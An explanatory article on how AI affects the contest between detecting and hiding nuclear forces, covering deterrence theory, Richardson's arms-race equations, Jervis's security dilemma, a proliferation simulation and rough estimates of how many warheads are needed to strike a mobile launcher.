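# Arms-race dynamics in military AI: how the contest between detection and concealment drives rival states to invest

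## What are states trying to find and hide, and what does AI add?

Nine states own nuclear weapons, and most of them protect at least part of their arsenal by hiding it, either on vehicles that move between concealed sites or on submarines that stay submerged for months. Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps both those searching for these weapons and those hiding them. Software trained to recognise objects can go through satellite pictures, radar images and sound recordings far faster than human analysts. Related software can generate false signals or show a commander which camouflage works against machine detection.

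Detection here means finding, identifying and tracking a military target with sensors and the software that reads them. Concealment means defeating detection through camouflage, decoys, dispersal, movement, silence, jamming and false data. Militaries did both long before computers, with tanks and ships as well as missiles. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a report by Burdette for the American research institute RAND, lists "hiding versus finding" among four basic military competitions that AI could alter. The stakes are higher with nuclear weapons, because a state that can no longer hide them may lose the ability to retaliate.

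### Deterrence by retaliation

To deter an enemy is to persuade it that attacking would bring it more harm than gain. Between nuclear-armed states, deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate, and the strength of that threat depends on the weapons that would survive the enemy's attack. Strategists call the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack second-strike capability. When two rivals both have it, and both know it, the result is mutual assured destruction. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) credits mutual assured destruction with part of the relative peace between nuclear powers in the last century.

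A nuclear deterrent depends more on whether its warheads would survive an attack than on how many there are. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that Britain has about 225 warheads and Russia about 4,400. Only about 40 of the British warheads are at sea at any moment, all on one submarine. If Russia cannot find that submarine, a surprise attack on everything else Britain has would still leave Russia facing about 40 nuclear explosions. A thousand warheads at ten known airfields would be a weaker deterrent, because an attacker would have only ten places to hit. Numbers still matter somewhat, because more launchers mean more targets for the attacker, and the surviving missiles have to get past any defences the attacker has.

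A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used. If it would leave the victim nothing to retaliate with, it is called a "splendid first strike". Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues adopt the usual test for stability, which the economist Thomas Schelling gave in 1960. The test is met if neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back by striking first. If one side can, it may be tempted to attack, and the weaker side may feel it has to use its weapons early for fear of losing them.

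Finding and destroying the weapons is one of three ways to take away a rival's second strike. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described the other two on the 80,000 Hours podcast. An attacker could disable the rival's nuclear command and control, which is the people, sensors, computers and communications a government uses to order, release or withhold nuclear weapons. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival had left. AI may affect all three, but the contest between detection and concealment is mostly about the weapons themselves.

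### Silos, vehicles and submarines

A silo is an underground launch tube with thick concrete walls and a heavy lid. Satellites can photograph silos, so their owner relies on their strength and on an attacker needing at least one accurate warhead for each. The United States keeps 400 long-range missiles in silos. Because concrete alone may not protect them, it also keeps the option of launch on warning, which means firing the missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, calculate that the president would have to give the order at least nine minutes before impact.

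Better detection adds little against a silo whose location is already known, but it might reveal whether the silo holds a missile. An attacker who cannot tell which silos are full has to target them all. China has about 320 silos for one type of long-range missile, according to Kristensen and Korda, and the US Department of Defense judged in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields.

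A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile and survives by moving and hiding. Crews park it under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and drive it in short bursts at night or under cloud. Russia and China rely on such vehicles for much of their land-based missile force. The United States has none. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that this is because the public would not have put up with nuclear missiles on the roads.

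A ballistic missile submarine carries long-range nuclear missiles and survives by staying undetected. The ocean is enormous, seawater blocks radar almost completely, and designers have spent decades making these boats quiet. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another. Most specialists regard ballistic missile submarines as the safest place to keep a nuclear weapon. One boat can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so an attacker who finds all but one boat has gained very little.

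Aircraft are the exception because they stand in the open on airfields and survive only if they take off in time or scatter to other bases. In 2025 Ukraine used conventionally armed drones to damage several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers on the ground. Satellite pictures from that year show Russia spreading its bombers over more airfields.

The table gives estimates by Kristensen and Korda for January 2026. The stockpile figures leave out retired warheads, and some of the launchers and aircraft also have non-nuclear roles.

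| State | Warheads in stockpile | Land-based missile launchers | Missile submarines | Aircraft with a nuclear role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 324 long-range, in silos and on vehicles | 13 | 60 heavy bombers, plus shorter-range aircraft |
| United States | 3,700 | 400, all in silos | 14 | 65 heavy bombers, plus fighters |
| China | 620 | 775, in silos and on vehicles | 6 | 20 bombers |
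| France | 290 | none | 4 | 50 fighters |
| United Kingdom | 225 | none | 4 | none |
| India | 190 | 88 | 3 | 48 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 126 | none in service | 36 |
| Israel | 90 | 50 | 5 that may carry nuclear cruise missiles | 50 |
| North Korea | 60 | number uncertain | none in service | none listed |

Britain deploys all its nuclear weapons on submarines, while Pakistan and North Korea have not yet deployed any at sea. An advance in submarine detection would therefore worry Britain but not Pakistan, and the reverse is true of an advance in spotting vehicles from space.

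### From sensor to strike

Destroying a hidden launcher takes five steps. A sensor has to pick up reflected light, a radar echo, heat, a radio signal or, at sea, sound from it. An analyst or a program has to notice an object worth a second look in that data, and then identify it as a real launcher rather than a timber lorry or a decoy. The searcher has to track the launcher as it moves. Then a weapon has to arrive while the tracked position is still accurate.

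The whole attempt fails if any step fails, so the probabilities of success at each step multiply. If each of the five steps works nine times in ten, independently of the others, the full chain works about six times in ten (0.9 to the fifth power is 0.59), and the chance that it works against every one of ten launchers is about one in two hundred. Real chances are not independent, since one good trick by the hider or one breakthrough by the searcher can shift the result for all ten launchers at once. But the calculation shows why a searcher can get much better at detection and still be nowhere near a disarming strike.

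Sensing is the first step in detection, and weather and darkness limit it. Ordinary camera satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, so they can photograph land only about 30 per cent of the time, according to Fetter and Sankaran. They checked weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four would have been visible from overhead at the same time for less than 1 per cent of the year. Continuous surveillance therefore requires radar. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) uses the satellite's motion to imitate a much larger antenna, and produces sharp images at night and through cloud.

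Satellites have become small and cheap, and they produce more pictures than people can look at. The American company Planet runs more than 150 shoebox-sized satellites that photograph the entire Earth every day, with each pixel covering about four metres of ground. A missile vehicle twenty metres long would span about five pixels, which may be enough to show that something is there but is too little to show what it is.

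### Where machine learning helps

Machine learning is the branch of AI that matters most here. Its programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. To build an image sorter, engineers start with a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple adjustable units, and give it random settings. They show it labelled pictures of cars, lorries and boats, for example, and after each round a correction procedure adjusts the settings to reduce the errors. With enough pictures, the network can usually sort new ones correctly. Some example pictures of missile launchers are easy to get because China parades its launchers through Beijing.

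AI helps most plainly with recognition and identification. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can digest, so a program that discards empty images saves human attention, the scarcest resource in the process. The US military has used such programs since Project Maven, which began in 2017 to pick out targets in drone footage from Iraq and Syria. It has also funded research on using AI to search satellite images for signs that North Korea or another adversary is preparing to launch a missile.

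A second use is sensor fusion, which combines data from several kinds of sensor to find what no single one shows reliably. A faint radar echo on a forest road and a brief radio signal from the same valley each prove little, but together they may justify a closer look. China is building such networks, mainly with American ships and bases in mind, as far as outsiders can tell. *China’s Surging AI-Fueled ‘Kill Web’ Battle Networks* (Trevithick, 2026) describes systems that join data from aircraft, ground stations, ships and satellites. It quotes Mike Rounds, a US senator on the armed services and intelligence committees, who thinks the Chinese have been adding AI to these systems much faster over the past year than Washington expected.

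Tracking is harder, because a launcher drops out of sight between satellite passes. Software can predict where it is likely to be from its last known position, its speed, the road map and its unit's habits. The prediction shrinks the search area, perhaps greatly, but remains uncertain until a sensor confirms it.

AI helps least at the final step, striking the mobile launcher. A long-range missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and the launcher can drive away in that time. The United States has never equipped its nuclear missiles to receive new target information in flight, for fear that an enemy would interfere with the link.

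AI does not replace a missing sensor. A program cannot recognise a launcher that no satellite photographed, and combining data from four sensors that all missed the launcher wrongly shows, with high confidence, that the road is empty.

A detection program can also greatly overestimate its own accuracy. Fetter and Sankaran recount an experiment, made public in 2021, in which the US Air Force trained a program to spot a missile seen at an angle. When testers gave it images of several missiles seen from almost straight above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90 per cent. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, and a modern system might pass that test. But even a better model would lack the right training data. A rival has no reason to reveal its wartime concealment methods in peacetime, so the searching state has to train its system on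 images of launchers that are not as well hidden as they would be in a war.

### Hiding from machines, and why rivals respond

Some of those tricks are old and cheap. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked from outside like an ordinary articulated lorry, of which there were hundreds of thousands on Soviet roads. Analysts could not have told them apart even in the sharpest satellite picture. Newer methods, known as counter-AI, target an opponent's AI system itself with measures such as patterns, decoys or false data that make it misread a scene. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops are learning to change how their vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's program mislabels them.

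When one state improves its detection, a rival has reason to buy more concealment or more missiles, which gives the first state reason to improve detection further. This can create a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe, whatever the first intended. It can also lead to an arms race, a competitive military build-up in which rivals' programmes drive one another to grow faster than normal modernisation would explain. Formal models of arms races go back about a century. Much military spending also has other causes. Kristensen and Korda count ageing equipment, corporate lobbying and the lack of treaties among the reasons states renew their arsenals, but they think the most important may be the wish to keep a secure second strike as adversaries' capabilities improve.

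This contest is hard to judge from outside because the same state is usually hiding its own forces while hunting for its rivals'. China is an obvious example. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), published in November 2026, relayed a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, whose writers worry that American AI could help to find and strike China's nuclear forces. Two weeks later, Trevithick described the Chinese networks that alarm American officials for much the same reason. A program trained on pictures of missile launchers can search for an enemy's launchers, and a commander can also use it to check whether his own are still visible through their netting. A rival that learns of the program cannot easily find out how it is being used, and that use may change by the next year.

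## Why does one state's investment push its rival to invest?

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of how the security dilemma can push two states to arm even when neither wants war. States can seldom protect themselves without threatening others. Between the world wars, for example, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that could do that could also raid another country's coast or cut off its trade. The British fleet therefore made Japan insecure, even though British leaders had no wish to do so.

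Jervis then asked why rivals are not always arming at full speed. He answered that the dilemma ranges from mild to severe over time, depending largely on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell the two apart.

### When the dilemma is mild and when it is severe

One way to measure the advantage is the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. When defence is cheaper than attack, a state can answer a build-up with a smaller one of its own, the rival's answer is smaller still, and the exchange dies down. When attack is cheaper, each answer has to be larger than the move that provoked it. The advantage also matters in a crisis, because a state that would do much better by striking first cannot safely wait to see what its rival intends.

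If rivals can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, a peaceful state can protect itself without frightening anyone, and a state that starts buying offensive weapons gives warning of its plans. Many diplomats of the 1930s doubted that anyone could tell them apart. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman, said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis thought this too pessimistic. He accepted that most weapons can serve both purposes, but argued that some, such as fixed fortresses, cannot be used to invade.

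Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". Because a state's second-strike capability is what protects it, a missile that can only destroy cities in retaliation counts as defensive. A system that finds and destroys the other side's missiles counts as offensive, even if its owner only wants to protect its own people. Jervis combined the two variables into four worlds and gave a nuclear example of each.

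| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot tell attack from defence** | Arms races and first strikes are likely. Each side relies on vulnerable missiles aimed at the other's missiles. | The dilemma is milder. Each side relies on land-based missiles that would mostly survive an attack. |
| **Rivals can tell them apart** | States can protect themselves without threatening others, but aggression may succeed. Each side relies on submarines, and submarine hunting works well. | The safest world. Each side relies on submarines that nobody can find. |

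Jervis thought in 1978 that nuclear deterrence gave states most of the benefits of a strong defence. The United States spent less than one per cent of its national income on deterring a direct attack. If the Soviet Union had tried to buy the ability to disarm it in a first strike, the United States could have offset the effort by spending much less on protecting its own forces. Better detection matters to the arms race mainly because it might make that protection more expensive.

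### Where detection AI fits

Detection AI does badly on the second variable, because the same software can serve warning, conventional war or a first strike.

Jervis classed warning systems as purely defensive, since knowing that an attack is coming does not make it easier to launch one. The American research on spotting North Korean launch preparations seems defensive in this sense, but a program has to find the missile to give the warning, and a commander can send the same coordinates to a bomber.

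Conventional war causes a similar difficulty. An army wants to find tanks and conventional missile launchers, but some launchers can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so the search can also expose nuclear forces. Jervis described a naval version of this problem. American officials wanted to hunt Soviet attack submarines to keep the Atlantic open to shipping, but the same ships and sensors might also have found Soviet nuclear-missile submarines. He thought it would be difficult, though not impossible, to build a force that could hunt the attack submarines without threatening the missile submarines.

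A first strike also needs tracking and fast weapons. A rival can observe some of the preparations, such as the number of radar satellites and where the weapons are based, but not what images the software was trained on or what orders its operators have. Those may be the only differences between a warning system and part of an attack plan.

Concealment is easier to classify as defensive, because a decoy cannot destroy anything. But the netting that protects a retaliatory missile would also hide preparations for an attack, and Jervis counted weapons that depend on surprise as almost always offensive.

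A state's belief in its own peaceful intentions makes an arms race worse. Jervis considered a world in which both sides had become very good at hunting submarines. He thought it unlikely, but he noticed that a peaceful state in that world could easily make the mistake of assuming that its rival knew it would never attack, and so see no harm in its own submarine-hunting programme.

### Richardson's equations

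Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also did pioneering work on the mathematics of weather, began putting this kind of rivalry into equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares their place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in economics. There are two equations, one for each country:

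dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The arms levels of the two countries are x and y, which researchers usually measure as spending, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The term ky is the first country's reaction to the second. The larger k is, the more the first country adds for each unit of arms its rival has. The term −ax slows the buildup, because arms are expensive and a country that already has many finds it harder to pay for more. The constant g stands for grievance, the hostility that would keep the first country arming even if neither side had any weapons. If g is negative, it stands for goodwill. The second country's equivalents of k, a and g are l, b and h. Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova (2025), in *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability*, describe k and l as measures of mutual fear.

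In this example, two identical countries have a = b = 0.4, k = l = 0.2 and g = h = 10, with spending measured in billions of dollars and time in years. When each country spends 30, fear adds 6 a year, expense subtracts 12 and grievance adds 10, so each country's spending rises at a rate of 4 a year. At 50 the terms cancel (10 − 20 + 10 = 0) and spending stops rising. If both countries start above 50, their spending falls toward that level.

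With identical countries the resting point is g/(a − k), so it moves a long way when k changes a little.

| Reaction (k = l) | Where spending settles | kl divided by ab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | nowhere: it rises by 10 every year | 1 |
| 0.5 | nowhere: it rises faster every year | 1.56 |

In the last row, two countries that start at 50 would each be spending about 308 after ten years.

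The right-hand column shows why. If the second country adds one unit of arms, the first wants k/a more units, and the second then wants l/b more for each of those. The second country's original unit therefore leads it to want another kl/(ab) units. If that number is below one, each round is smaller than the last and the total is finite, but if it is above one, each round is larger. Stability therefore requires ab > kl. Jervis made the same argument in words when he wrote about answers that are smaller than the moves that provoke them.

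Because k and l are multiplied together, one calm country can limit a nervous rival's spending. With k = 0.5 and l = 0.2, the product is 0.10, which is less than 0.16, so spending settles at 150 for the nervous country and 100 for the calm one.

The two sides can buy different things. Smith gives the example of castle builders competing with the makers of siege equipment, and x could equally be one state's spending on detection and y its rival's spending on concealment. Suppose a dollar of camouflage cancels ten dollars of detection. A hider that wants to cancel everything adds only ten cents for each dollar the searcher spends, but a searcher that insists on regaining its lead has to add ten dollars for each dollar of camouflage. Multiplying the two responses gives one, which is exactly on the border of instability. Cheap concealment therefore ends the race only if the searcher also gives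 up, or at least settles for less than it wanted. Jervis could be more hopeful because he had in mind states that wanted only security.

### What the equations leave out

The states in Richardson's model do not make decisions. He said that it described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Governments sometimes do stop to think, and they may hold back because they expect a rival to respond.

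The model also does not include war. Arms-race stability, in which spending settles down, is different from strategic stability, in which no state feels pressure to strike first. Two states could spend the same modest amount every year on missiles that are easy to destroy, and be in great danger in a crisis. They could also spend more and more on well-hidden missiles even though neither could ever disarm the other.

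Adding a third country can stop spending from settling at a stable level. Suppose three countries each have a = 0.4 and react to each of the others with k = 0.3. Any two of them alone would settle at 100. With all three, each country faces a combined reaction of 0.6 against a brake of 0.4, and spending grows without limit. This matters for detection because a state that builds it against one rival can usually use it, to some extent, against another.

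Another weakness is that the constants are fixed, although fear and hostility change with events. Martynyuk and colleagues let all of the constants vary over time and make hostility depend partly on public opinion. This is more realistic, but it also makes the equations easier to fit to almost any history.

Even the original version is hard to test. Richardson compared it with military spending by the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and found the accelerating growth he expected. But spending can also accelerate because of pressure from arms manufacturers at home, or because both sides are worried about another state. Smith concludes that real spending figures offer only limited evidence of stable equations like Richardson's. Spending by India and Pakistan appeared to fit such equations between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear.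 The equations are more useful for working out what would make a race settle than for predicting one.

They also assume that each country can see how strong the other is and respond at once. Neither is true of detection and concealment.

### Planning for what a rival might have

Cold War satellites could count missiles, with some difficulty, but a satellite picture of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) expects much of the new arms race to be hidden in algorithms and data centres, and rivals to rely on spies, defectors and hacking to learn what they can about it.

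A state that does not know how good its rival's detection is must risk either overestimating it and wasting money on decoys, or underestimating it and possibly losing its nuclear deterrent. Most governments would rather waste the money. Smith borrows a similar idea from biology, that a rabbit has more reason to be fast than the fox chasing it because the rabbit could lose its life and the fox only its dinner.

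Richardson's equations show roughly how overestimating a rival affects spending. If each country overestimates the other's arms by half, a true reaction of 0.2 works like one of 0.3, and spending settles at 100 instead of 50. A true reaction of 0.3 works like 0.45, and a race that would have settled no longer does. Secrecy can also delay a response, because a state cannot react to a program it doesn't know about. Bracken thought in 2020 that Pakistan and North Korea were slow to appreciate how much improved tracking threatened them.

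Most of the big weapons systems of the Cold War took a decade or more to build, according to Bracken. A rival may be able to improve its detection software in months. A state that waits for proof that its launchers are visible could therefore spend years exposed while it builds something better, so it has reason to order submarines or extra missiles before it knows whether it needs them. Its rival sees the order and has to guess whether it is a precaution or preparation for an attack.

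How early a state must act depends on how much it can lose and still be secure. Jervis recalls the American argument over whether to rush development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive if the Soviet Union built one first, while supporters thought catastrophe would then be "all but certain". The same disagreement is likely over detection. A country with a dozen missile submarines can wait longer for evidence than one with a few dozen launchers and nothing at sea.

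### Why a hider also builds detectors

A launcher's crew cannot tell by looking at a camouflage net whether it will fool detection software. The software may identify the launcher by its radar echo or the spacing of its wheels, even if its paint would deceive a person. The only good test is to photograph the hidden launcher and run the pictures through a detector at least as capable as the enemy's. Even a state that only wants to hide therefore has to build, steal or buy such a detector.

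Jervis described the same problem with submarines. A peaceful state could show its good intentions by giving up research on hunting submarines, but without that research it would not know what its rival might be able to do, and so could not be sure its own submarines were safe.

Some methods of training deception software also produce detection software. In a generative adversarial network, engineers train two neural networks against each other. One produces false images, the other tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Bracken expects such networks to be important in making false pictures of where a missile force is and how ready it is to fire.

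A detector built to test a state's own camouflage is far from a system for hunting a rival's missiles. It learns from pictures of the state's own vehicles, and Bracken argues that a searcher must watch and study the other side's missile operations for years to have a real chance of finding the missiles in a crisis. An outsider might therefore be able to tell a state that only tests its camouflage from one preparing to hunt by looking for satellites, surveillance flights and fast weapons. But the engineers and much of the software could move from testing to hunting, and a cautious rival would take that into account.

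The work is never finished, because a detector works well only while the pictures it was trained on resemble what it has to find. When the hider changes the shape of its netting or brings in a new decoy, the searcher has to notice the change and retrain the detector on new pictures. The hider then has to test its camouflage against the improved version. Richardson's equations treat a weapon as useful until its owner stops paying for it, but a detector can lose much of its value in an afternoon if the hider changes its camouflage.

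Bracken (2026) makes a broader version of this argument in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*. He writes that each improvement in military technology leads to a counter and no advantage lasts very long, so states have to put much more effort into research, both to stay ahead and to monitor their rivals. Some of that spending would continue even if neither side were trying to gain an advantage.

### Missiles and the hunt for them

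Bracken, a professor emeritus of management and political science at Yale, says that mobile missiles and the technologies used to hunt them co-evolve. He means that each puts pressure on the other and so affects how it develops, much as predators and prey do. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, he argues that each side's nuclear arsenal grew during the Cold War mainly because the other side's did. He expects arsenals to grow now because the other side's reconnaissance is improving.

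He describes the contest as one between two "value chains", a business term for the whole series of activities that turns raw inputs into a result. The United States is assembling one to hunt North Korean missiles. It might apply sensor fusion to drone video, satellite images, hacked phones and security cameras, and pass the results to weapons that can strike quickly. North Korea is assembling another to hide the missiles. Either state can improve its position by using what it already has more cleverly, so counting missiles and satellites misses most of the competition.

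Bracken's best example is American cruise missiles in Afghanistan. By the early 2000s they were so accurate that further improvement was hardly worth paying for. But it took 24 to 48 hours to approve a strike once someone had found a target, and the enemy learned to keep moving. In response, the United States sped up the review and cut the delay to an hour or less. He thinks this did more for the missile than better accuracy or a hundred extra missiles would have, though a rival counting weapons would not have noticed the change.

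Bracken lists decoys, doctored images and false electronic signals as ways hiders can respond, but he thinks they are most likely to deploy more nuclear missiles. He suggested in 2020 that this might be one reason for the growth that American intelligence forecast in China's arsenal. If he is right, a state that can find half of its rival's launchers could still face as many hidden ones as before once the rival has doubled its force.

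The search may also frighten states it was not meant for. Bracken points out that China and Russia would feel threatened by an all-out American programme to find North Korea's missiles, because the United States could aim the same sensors at them. He also thinks governments have a motive largely unrelated to any particular missile, since none of the great powers wants to fall behind in using AI for defence and hunting launchers is a well-defined task on which to learn.

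He does not think this makes an arms race automatic. In some periods of the Cold War, building weapons took priority over almost everything else, while in others the main aim was to slow down. One reason the American build-up slowed in the 1960s and 1970s was that the United States could already destroy every fixed target many times over and could not find the moving ones, so more warheads would have achieved little. Better detection could remove that reason for restraint by giving additional weapons targets to hit.

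Bracken says his business frameworks are a way to think about the problem and do not predict what will happen. He probably overstates the break with the past, because a rival's extra warheads still threaten missiles in silos, and a state can worry about warheads and satellites at the same time. His argument is more convincing if the new causes of arms racing add to the older ones rather than replace them.

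### A simulated race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, quantify a related contest, in which states without nuclear weapons might try to build them in secret. These states would try to hide laboratories and uranium plants from national intelligence agencies and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites worldwide.

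The simulation scores detection against concealment, meaning the technologies that help a state build a bomb unnoticed. Detection starts at 50 and concealment at 20, because detection has the advantage today. Allison and Herzog expect the concealment score to rise smoothly, because companies keep improving AI, 3D printing and design software for commercial reasons. It follows an S-shaped curve, rising fast at first and then levelling off at 120, because even perfect advice cannot remove the need for uranium and machinery. The detection score rises in steps, by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven, because governments have tended to improve inspections only after a scandal, as they did after discovering Iraq's secret programme in 1991. In an alternative "moonshot" scenario, governments invest early and heavily, and detection gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six.

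The chance of catching a secret programme depends on the gap between the scores:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The gap is the hiders' score minus the searchers'. The multiplier is 0.4, rising to 0.6 in the moonshot. The share of programmes that searchers catch falls steeply as the gap rises, from 98 per cent when hiders are ten points behind to 55 per cent when the scores are equal and 12 per cent when hiders are ten points ahead. It never falls below 10 per cent, because there is always some chance of a defector or a lucky find.

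Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 attempts a year worldwide to start a secret programme, supposing that about ten technically advanced states each have a half per cent chance of starting one in any year. They then run three speeds of progress over ten years. The table gives their results for the chance of at least one undetected programme. It also gives the year in which hiders overtake searchers, which follows from their equations.

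| Growth of hiding technology | Hiders overtake, ordinary detection | Chance of an undetected programme | Hiders overtake, moonshot | Chance of an undetected programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (0.23 a year) | year 6.3 | 16% | year 10.3 | 0.3% |
| Medium (0.33 a year) | year 4.4 | 23% | year 7.2 | 12% |
| Very fast (1.19 a year) | year 1.1 | 33% | year 1.4 | 32% |

The results depend almost entirely on when concealment overtakes detection. Before that date, searchers catch nearly every programme. Afterwards, nine in ten go undetected, which adds about 0.045 undetected attempts a year. The moonshot seems to work so well against slow growth because it delays the overtaking by four years, to just after the simulation ends. A fifteen-year run with no further improvement in detection would have shown the risk returning.

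In another version, states make more attempts when they see that hiding is easy, and the rate can rise to nearly four times its starting level. This makes no difference when growth is slow, because the gap never becomes large enough. With very fast growth, the chance of at least one undetected programme rises from 33 to 76 per cent, and the moonshot lowers it only to 59 per cent. When growth is that fast, Allison and Herzog would put more effort into controlling the technology and reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

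The model is meant as an aid to thinking, and its inputs are largely judgements. Nobody can measure whether detection stands at 50 today or whether a new group of satellites is worth 12 points. The two technologies also don't respond to each other in the model. Detection improves on fixed dates however far ahead the hiders are, and hiding technology grows at the same rate whatever inspectors do. Unlike Richardson's model, which is built entirely on reaction, this one has almost none, apart from the bolder states in the second version. A real government that saw itself losing would presumably spend more before year seven.

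The simulation also shows that a side that improves continuously can overtake one that improves in occasional jumps, even from a long way behind. Allison and Herzog think commercial technology mostly helps the hider in secret bomb programmes. Bracken thinks it mostly helps the searcher in the hunt for mobile missiles, because image recognition, cloud computing and cheap sensors come from commercial markets. If both views are right, AI could make it easier to build a nuclear weapon in secret and harder to hide it once it is on a launcher.

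## Can AI find mobile missile launchers?

For most of the year, a rival can find a mobile launcher without AI. Russia and China keep most of theirs in garrisons, fixed bases that are clearly visible in satellite images. The search becomes difficult when crews drive the launchers out in a crisis, because a launcher may then come into the open only to change hiding places or to fire.

The blogger pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that tracking launchers matters only if the defender has had some warning, because a surprise attack would catch most of them at their bases. A government can guard against this by keeping a few launchers on the road at all times, but that wears out vehicles and crews and means driving nuclear weapons around the countryside in peacetime.

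Between these two situations there is a short, dangerous period when the crews are preparing to leave. Fetter and Sankaran worry that a state able to detect those preparations would be tempted to destroy the launchers before they scatter if war seemed close. AI is well suited to detecting the preparations because the base does not move, so software can compare today's picture with hundreds of earlier ones and pick out open garage doors or newly arrived fuel lorries. Searching a province for a vehicle that left yesterday is much harder.

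### How far a launcher can get

Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher on flat, open ground, and the crew then drives off at 50 km/h in an unknown direction. After 5 minutes the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 55 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time, so after 30 minutes it is about 1,960 square kilometres.

An attacker who loses sight of the launcher can still try to destroy everything in the area it could have reached since then. If a warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres, it covers about 28 square kilometres. The attacker then needs about 2 warheads after 5 minutes and about 70 after 30 minutes. These figures are too low because circles leave gaps unless they overlap, and covering the 5-minute area completely would take 4 warheads.

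The calculation changes a great deal if a launcher has to stay on one road, because it can only have gone forwards or back. After 30 minutes it is somewhere on a 50-kilometre stretch, and each warhead covers six kilometres of that.

| Time from picture to explosion | Greatest distance travelled | Area to cover | Warheads, open ground | Warheads, single road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4 km | 55 km² | 2 | 2 |
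| 20 minutes | 17 km | 870 km² | 31 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 25 km | 1,960 km² | 70 | 9 |
| 60 minutes | 50 km | 7,850 km² | 280 | 17 |

These simple calculations are close to published estimates. Fetter and Sankaran, drawing on Glaser and Fetter (2016), estimate that an attacker needs between several and a dozen warheads for a launcher on a single road, and at least several dozen if the launcher can choose among several roads or drive off them.

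Real terrain restricts a launcher less than a single road but more than a flat plain. On rough ground, a launcher slowed to 15 km/h could reach only about 180 square kilometres in half an hour, which six or seven warheads would cover. Mountains confine it to valleys, but they also provide tunnels and may shelter it from the blast. A dense road network near a city is almost as good for the crew as open ground. If the launcher were sturdy enough that a warhead had to explode within 1.5 kilometres to destroy it, covering open ground would take four times as many warheads.

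The delay in the table runs from when the satellite takes its picture to when the warhead explodes. In that time, the picture has to reach the ground, a person or a program has to recognise the launcher, a commander has to decide whether to strike, and the missile has to fly. AI can shorten the recognition step from perhaps half an hour to a minute. With a 30-minute flight, that would cut the delay from 60 minutes to 31 and the number of warheads needed per launcher from about 280 to about 75. Attacking 100 launchers would still take about 7,500 warheads, roughly twice the entire American stockpile.

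Most of the remaining delay is flight time, so the attacker would gain most from correcting the warhead's aim in flight. The American warheads in service cannot manoeuvre once the missile releases them, about ten minutes after launch. But the United States developed manoeuvring warheads in the 1970s, and Fetter and Sankaran say that such warheads can change course by hundreds of kilometres in the last minute of flight. If a satellite could send a new position five minutes before impact, the top row of the table would apply again. This would require the kind of in-flight radio link that the United States has so far avoided for fear of interference.

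A closer weapon would also shorten the delay. An armed drone circling overhead might strike within a minute or two of finding a launcher, and a conventional bomb would then be enough to destroy it. But the attacker would have to keep drones flying over the defender's territory. Israel managed this over Iran in 2025, but it would be far harder over Russia or China.

### Watching a country from orbit

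Satellites can fly over any country without permission, but each one spends only a few minutes above a given place at a time. Planet, a company that photographs the whole Earth every day with shoebox-sized satellites, also has 21 larger ones with a resolution of half a metre. Together, the larger satellites pass over a target about six times a day. In the four hours between passes, a launcher could drive 200 kilometres. Planet plans to offer up to 30 passes a day, which would cut the average gap to 48 minutes and the distance to 40 kilometres. All these satellites carry ordinary cameras, so night and cloud make the real gaps longer.

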